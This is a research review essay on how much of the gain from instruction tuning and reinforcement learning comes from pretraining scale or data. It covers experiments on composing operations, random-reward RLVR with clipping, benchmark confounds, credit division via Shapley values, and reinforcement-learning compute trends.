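Qu tested this on a task with two operations. *F* moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and *G* adds three to the first digit, starting again from zero after nine. Applying *F* to 48215 gives 82154, and applying *G* to that gives 12154. Each test problem was a sequence of two to four operations that included both *F* and *G*.

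Qu used three small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and prepared each in six ways. Some versions learned only *F*, and others learned both operations. Some then saw 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. All went through the same reinforcement learning, with a reward only if every step was correct. The table shows the share of 150 new problems that each version solved at least once in 64 attempts, before and after reinforcement learning.

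| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| *F*, then 100 sequences | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| *F*, then 300 sequences | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| *F* and *G* | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| *F* and *G*, then 100 sequences | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| *F* and *G*, then 300 sequences | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

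After learning both operations, all three models carried out each one almost perfectly, but none solved any problems that mixed them. Reinforcement learning then did not help the two Qwen models, which is consistent with the claim in *Select and Improve* that knowing the parts is not enough. After seeing only 100 examples of mixed sequences, the models could solve some problems before reinforcement learning, which then raised their scores substantially, even at 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore did more than make a few familiar answers reliable, although the models might have found more of the answers without it if given more attempts.

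Gemma seems to be an exception, rising from 0% to 50% on average over three runs. But Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. It may have succeeded as few as six times in roughly 128,000 attempts, and those successes were enough for reinforcement learning to build on. A researcher who had looked only at the 150 test problems would have concluded that Gemma couldn't combine the operations at all and that reinforcement learning had created the ability.

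This result also helps to reconcile the other experiments. Yuan and colleagues' model may have learned to combine *f* and *g* because it occasionally got a combination right at the start, while the model in *Select and Improve* may have failed because it never did. Neither result would then apply to reinforcement learning in general. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable when the model can already solve most problems with enough attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' tests. If successes are rare but do occur, training can build on them until the model solves problems that the base model would practically never solve.

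Qu's other measurement did less well. The versions that learned only *F* and then saw 300 mixed sequences scored close to 0% on *G* alone, yet they used *G* correctly inside some longer solutions. A test of isolated steps can therefore miss a skill a model has. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already does. The experiments also used tiny models and an artificial task with only two known steps. A proof or a large program can be broken into steps in many ways, and nobody has yet shown that these measurements can predict the effect of reinforcement learning on such tasks.

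## Do the gains depend on the base model's size or on its training data?

Qu's experiments suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model could do beforehand. A developer could improve those earlier abilities by pretraining a larger model on more text, or by choosing text with more solved problems, worked reasoning, or questions with answers. Released models usually differ in both size and data, so the most useful experiments hold one of them fixed or correct for it.

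### Early tests of size

The first results suggested that only large models benefit from instruction tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), a Google team rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and sorted them into 12 kinds of task. They tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on some kinds and tested it on others. The tuned model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt.

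The team then repeated the tuning on models of five sizes. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the tuning substantially improved the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but made those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 tasks may have used up the small models' capacity, while the large ones had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

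The results from Wei and colleagues don't establish a minimum size. T0, with 11 billion parameters, improved on unfamiliar tasks, and they cite a similar gain for a model with only 140 million parameters when the prompt included worked examples. Their own small models may also have done worse because of the training settings, since the team seems to have used the same learning rate and number of training steps at every size.

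Other results from the same experiments are mixed. Tuning on more kinds of task kept improving performance on unfamiliar ones, as we would expect if tuning teaches something general. But FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that mostly amount to completing a sentence or paragraph. Tuning helped little where the task already resembled pretraining, which suggests that much of its benefit elsewhere came from making the request clear.

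Anthropic found a similar pattern with RLHF. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the company trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and averaged their accuracy on seven standard tests. Without worked examples in the prompt, RLHF lowered the accuracy of the small models and raised that of the two largest (13 billion and 52 billion parameters). With worked examples, the two largest did about as well after RLHF as before. So RLHF probably helped the large models use what they already knew, which worked examples could do just as well.

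Size may not be the only reason the small models lost accuracy. Nearly all the human comparisons were between answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so, as Bai and colleagues point out, the reward models were trained on few answers like those a small model gives. Training was also less stable at small sizes. People still preferred the small models' answers after RLHF to those from before it, which makes this another case where preference rose while accuracy fell.

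For much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which measures drift from the starting model, at every model size. When all the models trained with the same reward model, their curves were roughly parallel, so a given amount of drift raised reward by about the same amount at every size. By this measure, a larger model mainly starts from a higher level. Bai and colleagues tentatively suggest using this relationship to distinguish new skills from a change of focus among existing behaviours. As long as reward keeps rising in proportion, training would only be changing the focus. However, they expect this pattern whenever the model changes only slightly, and a small change can still teach a narrow skill.

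*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reported that modest alignment interventions help more as models grow and don't harm large ones.

More recent small models can gain a lot from post-training. The best GSM8K score researchers could get from SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, rose by 24 points between pretraining and the final model. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), RLVR improved a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters by an average of 28.5 points and the 7-billion-parameter version by 23.5, although the smaller model started lower. Larger models sometimes gain more from the same data, as Llama 3 did on grade-school problems, but small ones don't generally get worse. These newer results are for mathematics, which the training targeted. Google and Anthropic saw losses on tasks that their tuning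 didn't cover, and a small model might still get worse at tasks outside its training.

### The same tuning for 56 base models

Small models may do better now partly because their pretraining data has changed. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested how much such changes matter, using 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They studied "training on the test task", in which developers use their knowledge of the tests to choose training data, for instance by adding multiple-choice questions because an important test uses them. The term doesn't refer to test questions leaking into the training data.

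They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices. They then fitted a simple formula to the scores:

accuracy = *r* + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N*,

where *C* is pretraining compute and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. Below the threshold *c*, extra compute brings no improvement. Above it, accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute. The number of interest is θ, the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

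The researchers measured θ before and after tuning all the models on the same data. They tuned the models on about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests, and on about 600,000 examples for mathematics. The table includes MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and versions of HellaSwag and ARC (school-level questions) that the researchers rewrote in the style of MMLU.

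| Gap between newer and older models (points) | Before tuning | After the same tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

After tuning, none of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

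The researchers also created such a gap on purpose by tuning half of a matched set of older models on the task data. Those models then led the other half by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When the researchers then tuned both halves, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

On the knowledge tests, most of the newer models' lead came from the question format. ARC and HellaSwag normally don't show the model a list of options. Instead, the model's answer is the option it rates most probable as a continuation of the question. When ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU were all tested this way, newer models had no significant lead on any of the three. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models were better at multiple choice but did not necessarily know more. The mathematics result is harder to interpret, because a model could learn much more than a format from 600,000 examples.

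Pretraining compute predicted the models' scores much better once they had all had the same preparation. As the older models trained on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, the share of variation in MMLU accuracy explained by compute alone rose from 63% to 95%. The compute at which models began to score above chance also fell, from about 10²² operations (roughly that of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters) to about 6 × 10²⁰ (roughly that of one with 410 million). The Pythia models' pretraining data probably contained little that resembled these tests, and at first they all scored no better than chance, so making them larger seemed not to help. After tuning, they improved with compute at much the same rate as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

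So the data largely determined how well a base model did before tuning, while compute largely determined how well it did afterwards. This is good evidence that pretraining scale matters for tuned models, at least on these tests, but it doesn't show whether the larger models had learned more in pretraining or learned more from the tuning. Equal scores at the same compute may also hide some progress made after 2023. Many of the newer models were smaller and trained on more text than older estimates of the best balance between the two recommended, yet they matched older models with the same compute. For instance, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 came close to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

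### Rewards that contain no information

Pretraining data can also affect what reinforcement learning does. Shao and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse rewards. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and specialises in mathematics. It solved 49.4% of MATH500 before this training.

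| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the 21-point gain must have come from something already in the model. A reward for wrong answers can still contain some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers were nearly right, so the reward often reinforced mostly sound reasoning.

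Models from other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 (a predecessor of Olmo 3), barely improved or got worse with the same random and wrong rewards. OLMo 2 improved significantly only with correct rewards. Some of these models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference between families.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math used code in a way the other models did not. In 65% of its MATH500 answers, it wrote a Python program and predicted its output without being able to run it. It got 61% of these answers right, compared with 28% of those without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 95%. Across the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model had switched to code.

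How can random rewards strengthen a habit?

GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so a random reward pushes any given kind of answer up as often as down. These pushes should cancel out, but GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move. Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a token is over 20% more probable than when the model wrote the answers, further rewards don't affect it, but penalties still do. Once it is over 20% less probable, only rewards affect it. A token with a probability of 30% can hit either limit. A token at 90% can't become 20% more probable, because that would exceed 100%, so it can only hit the lower limit, where rewards push it back up. Over many updates, this favours tokens that were already likely.

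When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer raised accuracy or the use of code within 650 steps, though individual runs could improve or decline by chance. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues make clipping their main explanation and say such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

A prompt could produce much of the same gain. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version went from 36.2% to 60.4%. The same sentence reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score of 49.4% is rather low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt.

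Some other models did worse when they used code. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used it in 92% of its answers and got 40% of those right, compared with 62% of its answers without code. Almost all of its improvement in training came from no longer using code. OLMo 2 never wrote code as a base model, but did so in 98% of its answers after instruction tuning, and was right only about half as often with code as without. Instruction tuning had evidently taught it to write code, but not well enough to help it answer correctly.

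Correct rewards seem to do more than surface an existing habit. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with them, its use of code first rose sharply, then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. Correct rewards also still helped when given only for answers without code, whereas rewarding the box alone stopped working under that restriction. So the experiment shows that surfacing a habit can produce a large gain, but not that all of RLVR's effect comes from doing so.

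Size mattered somewhat within the Qwen family. The 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model took longer to improve with random rewards and gained only 4.9 points on AMC, a harder test. Shao and colleagues suspect that larger models retain more from pretraining that random rewards can bring out.

### Did the model remember the answers?

Qwen's training data might have contained the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such contamination makes reinforcement learning results unreliable, and examines random rewards and rewards for wrong answers as well as correct ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 models from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. To find the layers responsible, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. This criterion is weak because the model could also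 have got the question right by switching to code.

Shao and colleagues' own results give some reason to suspect memorisation. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a few points mean little, but smaller gains on new problems are what we would expect if the models had memorised old ones.

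Other observations fit less well with simple recall. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it can't have memorised only the final answers. But when they put a problem in a different story, the model stopped using code. It may have learned procedures that it applies only to problems with familiar wording.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studied random rewards and clipping, using training problems that its researchers believe were not in Qwen2.5-Math's training data. The model is therefore less likely to have already known these problems, but it could still have seen the test problems. The paper argues that training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

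Qwen may have learned to reason in code, or it may have memorised solutions. The difference matters a great deal in deciding whether to call the result an ability, but less in deciding between size and data, because both explanations depend on what the training text contained. Llama and OLMo models of about the same size presumably had less of the relevant text in their training data.

### Habits that prepare a model for reinforcement learning

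Code is useful for some mathematics problems, but other habits could help a model learn from its own attempts at almost any task. Qu describes a 2025 study by Gandhi and colleagues that identified four of them: checking one's work, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the desired result. Models that started without these habits improved less under the same reinforcement learning. A model that had stopped improving could make substantial gains after further pretraining on text rich in these habits.

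The further pretraining is the most informative part because it changes the data without making the model larger. Habits such as checking its work would help a model improve, since reinforcement learning can't reinforce checking unless it leads to a correct answer in some of the model's attempts. But these habits could have come from ordinary pretraining text, deliberate mid-training or instruction tuning, so their importance for reinforcement learning doesn't by itself support crediting pretraining.

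Qu also cites Zhao and colleagues (2025, a different team from the one that tested URIAL), who controlled the mixture of pretraining data. Across several model sizes and algorithms, reinforcement learning tended to concentrate on patterns the mixture had already established. When the mixture changed, the same reinforcement learning amplified different patterns.

Qu also summarises a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which examined pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning together in controlled reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning helped most on tasks near the limit of what the model could already do. Without increasing total compute, spending part of the budget on mid-training could also make the later gains carry over much better to new problems.

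Qu, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that checkpoints with better scores after instruction tuning could end up worse after identical reinforcement learning. Pass@*k* at large *k* and prediction error on held-out examples were better predictors of performance after reinforcement learning. If this is right, a developer who chooses pretraining data only to raise the base model's scores may be choosing the wrong data for later training.

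### How much of an assistant is already in a base model?

Developers now add data during pretraining to prepare the model for post-training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues list Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo as models whose developers explicitly included instruction data in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues had used an earlier version of OLMo because its developers had not deliberately added such data. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly by testing how they affected benchmark scores, which can favour test-like text even if nobody adds it on purpose.

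A small share of such text can matter. The multiple-choice data that removed the 7-point gap on MMLU contained about 30 million tokens, and the models trained on it three times. The three passes together equal less than 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training mixture, which includes instruction data and reasoning traces. If 1% of that mixture consisted of instructions with answers, that 1% would contain over 1,000 times as much text as LIMA's training set.

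Including instruction data in mid-training makes the base model a less useful baseline. Suppose a developer moves a million solved problems from instruction tuning to mid-training. The final model might be about as good as before, but the base model would score higher, so post-training would appear to add less. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did something similar when they tuned older models on task data and reproduced the lead that newer models had over older ones.

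Such additions also limit what we can infer about ordinary pretraining from many of the Qwen experiments, including those in which base models caught up after hundreds of attempts and those that trained only 13 parameters.

Checkpoints from before mid-training are a better baseline, if the developers publish them. For instance, the results for pretrained Olmo 3 models in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* can't depend on mid-training data. They could still depend on solved problems in the main pretraining text. Ruling that out would take a second model of the same size, trained on the same amount of text but without the solved problems.

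## Which reading credits post-training gains to pretraining scale?

A tuned model's score depends on its size, its pretraining text and its post-training, so the score alone doesn't show how much credit belongs to pretraining scale. People who give most of the credit to scale need something like the following argument:

1. The base model already had the ability.
2. It had the ability because of the scale of pretraining.
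3. Post-training only made the ability reachable.
4. Whatever only makes an ability reachable deserves little credit.

If all four premises are true, the gains that appear after post-training are mostly due to pretraining scale. OpenAI claims that RLHF "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, but this doesn't settle whether GPT-3 had them because of its size, or how much credit RLHF deserves for unlocking them.

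### Was the ability there, and was scale the reason?

Abilities the base model already had can explain many of the gains from post-training, but not all of them. The evidence for this explanation is good for broad knowledge and for many gains in mathematics. A prompt of under 100 bytes was probably enough to bring the larger Olmo 3 model to 72% on grade-school math problems, and base models often catch up with their tuned versions when given hundreds of attempts. The evidence is much weaker where reinforcement learning taught a model to combine operations it had hardly ever combined before.

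It is harder to show that scale is the reason, because the content of the pretraining text also matters. For instance, training with random rewards helped a Qwen mathematics model far more than other models of about the same size. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers must vary the amount of pretraining while keeping the kind of text fixed.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games from the website Lichess, so a longer pretraining run meant more text of the same kind. They then tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and afterward trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding them only if every move was right.

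The better a model had learned to predict human games, the more puzzles it solved after reinforcement learning. With the most reinforcement learning, the rank correlation reached 0.99, so ranking the models by prediction error gave almost the same order as ranking them by final score. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. This is good evidence that more pretraining on the same kind of text leads to better models after tuning. However, all the chess text was relevant to the puzzles, and extra pretraining on general web text might improve any one skill less.

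Even if the base model had the ability, post-training may have done more than make it accessible. Shen and colleagues tracked how reinforcement learning changed the probability of individual moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three. In other cases, it made the model more confident in a wrong move.

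When reinforcement learning raises the probability of moves that started below 5%, it can surface moves the model already had and still, for practical purposes, create the ability to solve the puzzle. A model that makes a move 4% of the time has about an even chance of making it at least once in 16 attempts, so it could already find the move. But it would produce a solution that needs three such moves only about once in 16,000 attempts. The comparison also starts from the model after instruction tuning, so it doesn't show what the base model could do.

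### Does making an ability reachable deserve little credit?

A change that takes little compute can have a large effect. This weakens the usual reason for giving post-training little credit for making abilities accessible, which is that it takes so little compute. Tuning InstructGPT, for example, took about 1.8% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small change that had a large effect. The paper used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways to train models on mathematics problems. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision, which takes very little extra compute, raised the projected success rate for very long training from 52% to 61%.

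The same change made little difference to the same model once researchers had improved the rest of the method. How much credit the change deserves therefore depends on what else they had already changed, and the same problem arises when dividing credit between pretraining and post-training.

A better reason to give little credit for access is that many methods can provide it, so no particular one seems to deserve much. A short prompt, a set of poems or three handwritten rules can each get a base model to answer questions. Pretraining has no comparable substitute, since tuning barely helps a network with random weights.

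This works well for basic instruction following, but much less well for the quality of a released assistant. Both the models tuned on poems and the newer base models with a good prompt did clearly worse than ordinary tuned models. So basic instruction following is easy to get without ordinary post-training, but developers have had to work hard for the remaining gains.

The value of access also depends on what users can do without it. Suppose a base model gives the right diagnosis in one attempt out of 50, and nobody can tell which attempt is right. The model is useless for diagnosis, even if pretraining taught it all the medicine it needs. If tuning makes it right nine times out of ten, tuning has made it useful. In mathematics or programming, a program may be able to check the answers, so a user could run the base model 50 times or more and keep an answer that passes. Tuning then mainly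 reduces the number of attempts needed.

The answer also depends on whether we want to explain a model's performance or a change in it. Interconnects quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that most of the improvements in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training, and that a larger base model was still to come. If two versions share a base model, pretraining scale is the same for both and can't explain why one is better. It could still explain why post-training could improve the base model so much.

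The premise that making an ability accessible deserves little credit is therefore reasonable when the question is where a model's knowledge came from. But it is false as a general rule about credit, and without it, even if pretraining taught the ability, it doesn't follow that pretraining deserves the credit for the gain.

### Dividing the credit in an invented example

Credit is hard to divide between pretraining scale and post-training even when we have every score we could want, as a simple example with invented scores shows.

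| Invented test score | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10 | 40 |
| Large model | 30 | 80 |

The large tuned model scores 70 points more than the small untuned one. If we tune the small model and then move to the large one, tuning adds 30 points and size adds 40. If we move to the large model and then tune it, size adds 20 and tuning adds 50. The scores are the same, but tuning accounts for 43% of the gain in the first order and 71% in the second.

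The difference comes from an interaction. Size alone adds 20 points and tuning alone adds 30, which would bring the score to 60. The large tuned model scores 80, so another 20 points appear only when the model is both large and tuned:

80 − 40 − 30 + 10 = 20.

Whichever input we add second gets all 20 points. One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over both, which gives each input its Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley:

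tuning = (30 + 50) / 2 = 40,

size = (20 + 40) / 2 = 30.

With two inputs, this amounts to splitting the interaction equally. The method has some appeal because it treats the inputs alike and the shares add up to the whole gain. But the equal split is the analyst's choice. We could measure the size of the interaction more precisely, but that wouldn't show which input it belongs to, because it wouldn't exist without both.

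Many decisions don't require dividing credit between pretraining scale and tuning. A developer who already has the large untuned model should expect tuning to add 50 points, and one who has only the small model should expect 30. Dividing the credit becomes a problem when someone asks what share of the final score is due to size.

Whether tuning helps the large model or the small one more depends on how we measure improvement. Tuning adds more points to the large model's score, but it multiplies the small model's score by 4 and the large model's by about 2.7.

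Real scores can favour either size or tuning. For OpenAI's small and large models on HellaSwag, the test of sensible continuations, the same averaging attributes about 25 points to size and about 2 to tuning. For the Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K, it attributes about 6 points to size and about 23 to tuning. The comparisons aren't equivalent, because OpenAI's models differed in size by a factor of more than 100 and the Llama models by a factor of less than two. An input will look more important if we vary it more, which is a further difficulty with such accounts.

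Pretraining's share of the credit also depends on the starting point. The accounts above start from a small pretrained model, so they measure the gain from making it larger. Starting from random weights would give pretraining a much bigger share, because tuning achieves almost nothing without it. But that share would cover pretraining as a whole, and pretraining even a small model would account for much of it.

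### What the readings imply for scale

The surfacing reading credits pretraining with the ability, which supports the strong scaling claim that more pretraining compute is enough to increase ability. It also exposes a weakness in that claim, because GPT-3 didn't give better answers when asked, even though scale may have given it the ability to write them.

Someone who holds the strong claim can reply that it was always about ability, not behaviour. That is consistent, but it makes the claim less useful, because the claim would then predict only what a larger model could do once somebody finds the right prompt or tuning, not what the model will do for its users.

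On the contribution reading, post-training is a separate input, and one way to value it is by how much extra pretraining would have had the same effect. Davidson and colleagues call this the compute-equivalent gain. If an improved model with training compute *C* does as well as an unimproved one with compute *C*′, the gain is *C*′/*C*. For InstructGPT, they estimate a gain of more than 3,900 on human preferences, more than 130 on some language benchmarks and none on many others. The 3,900 multiplies the gains from two steps. Instruction tuning improved a well-prompted model more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and reinforcement learning then added more than a 130-fold increase did. They consider this figure too optimistic, because the reinforcement learning trained the model for the same preferences that the test measured. A high gain can also mean that extra pretraining hardly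 helps on that test, and if no amount of it would help, the ratio has no meaning. The measure is useful for planning because it estimates how much pretraining compute would be needed to replace tuning at one model size, but it doesn't show where the ability came from.

A third possibility is that pretraining and post-training each make the other more valuable. Lambert takes a similar position in Interconnects. He thinks a larger base model lets post-training progress faster, and that this is why the biggest companies still build enormous computing clusters even though most of the gains that users notice appear during post-training. He calls pretraining "arguably the most important part" of the process.

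Lambert nevertheless objects to calling post-training "superficial". He accepts LIMA's finding that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and improve its scores on chat tests, but points out that such gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. His main counterexample is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. This training can teach a base model to write out a full chain of reasoning, and the model can then do better on a range of reasoning tests. Writing out the steps is a matter of style, but it also changes which problems the model can solve.

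This objection seems right­, because a format can carry part of an ability.

Lambert's other argument is less convincing. He calls the success of reinforcement learning the "ultimate endorsement" of his view, because training on a few thousand problems can now achieve more than training on millions of worked solutions used to. But the number of problems understates how much the model trains on. Khatri and colleagues normally used 768 attempts in each training step, so 1,000 steps would involve 768,000 attempts, however few problems they came from. Quick learning from a small set of problems may therefore reflect a great deal of practice rather than latent ability.

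Shen and colleagues measured complementarity directly. They fitted the formula

score = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *T*) × (log₁₀ *C* − log₁₀ *C*_ref),

where *L* is the model's prediction error after pretraining, *N* its number of parameters, *T* the number of pretraining tokens and *C* the compute spent on reinforcement learning. *C*_ref is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the score by *g*, and *g* was larger for models with more pretraining tokens and, to a lesser extent, for larger models. So extra reinforcement learning was worth more after longer pretraining. This is the interaction from the invented example, in a form that applies to any amount of either input.

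The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two stages. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. At the best split, a little extra compute helps equally in either stage, so neither deserves more credit for the next improvement. These shares apply to solving a puzzle in one attempt. When the models had 16 attempts, reinforcement learning helped the larger ones very little, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. The pattern also may not hold beyond the conditions tested, since models that already solved most of the easy puzzles showed smaller gains because they had little room to improve.

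*IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of how to allocate compute within reinforcement learning, likewise finds that results depend on how the base model and the training problems interact, as well as on total compute. A given amount of post-training is therefore unlikely to be equivalent to the same amount of pretraining for every model.

### Could any result refute the surfacing reading?

The claim that tuning only ever surfaces what pretraining taught is false. Tuning taught Llama 3 8B about news events from after its knowledge cutoff, which pretraining can't have done. The remaining dispute is mostly about skills, because it is much harder to show that the pretrained model lacked a skill.

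In Interconnects, Lambert describes reinforcement learning as strengthening behaviours already latent in the pretraining data. This is a sensible working assumption, but its defenders can explain away almost any result. If the base model fails in 1,000 attempts, they can say it might have succeeded in a million. If it fails in a million, they can say that perhaps it could do each step separately, and if it can't do the steps, that a better prompt might have helped. The assumption is untestable if it allows all of these replies with no limit set in advance.

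To make the claim testable, researchers would have to decide before the experiment what counts as the ability, how much help the base model may have and what score it must reach. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers one way to state such a limit, as a maximum program length for a given score, but does not specify the numbers.

Repeated sampling can also give a clear result. If a base model fails a problem in all of 10,000 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.03%. Suppose it also fails with the best prompts researchers can find, its pretraining text contains no solutions of that kind, and it solves the problem half the time after reinforcement learning. This would refute the claim that the base model could already solve the problem within 10,000 attempts, but not the weaker claim that it had already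 learned every step.

Refuting the weaker claim would require reinforcement learning to produce a step that the base model couldn't carry out under any reasonable prompt. Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment with symbol-rewriting rules comes fairly close to testing this. The near-zero scores on problems that need a new strategy suggest that reinforcement learning rarely produces such a step, so the weaker claim has survived some real tests.

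The contribution reading can become untestable in the same way. If every improvement in reliability counts as a new ability, any successful tuning run confirms it.

### How much compute post-training now uses

The small amount of compute used for tuning once supported the view that it teaches little, but some developers now use far more. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says training the model took 2.788 million GPU-hours, of which post-training took only 5,000, or about 0.2%. That figure probably leaves out much of the work behind the model's post-training, because DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason partly from the company's R1 models, which were trained separately.

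DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the same company, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI said it used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* describes Grok 4's training as reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

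Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an agency's blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. It also claims that this is now true of frontier laboratories in general, but one company's disclosure about one model is weak support for that.

These comparisons also depend on whether they measure money or computation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assumes in its cost estimates that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's maximum speed and reinforcement learning only 5% to 20%, because so much of reinforcement learning's time goes to generating text. At the middle of those ranges, a chip performs half as many operations in an hour of reinforcement learning as in an hour of pretraining. A company could therefore spend the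 same amount on each and still do two-thirds of the computation in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing tenfold for long. R1-Zero's was 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and two tenfold increases would bring that to nearly four times pretraining compute. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports on an Epoch AI analysis of where the limits might be.

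Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, is more pessimistic about the returns. Using OpenAI's published results, he estimates that increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold gives roughly the same gain as letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers. He attributes the impressive early gains to the very low starting point, and expects most later ones to require longer reasoning for every answer. If so, part of the credit belongs to the compute a model uses while answering, which is part of neither pretraining nor post-training. But the contribution of this compute is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, which also teaches many models to make good use of a long answer.

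### Scale, but of post-training

If performance keeps improving as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, the gains may come from the scale of post-training. This would count against the claim that pretraining compute is enough.

Khatri and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning has predictable returns of its own. They describe the success rate *R* after an amount of compute *C* as

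*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling that training approaches, and *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. *B* determines how steeply the curve rises. When *B* is 2, roughly its value for their best method, the model makes 90% of the possible gain by three times *C*_mid and 99% by ten times.

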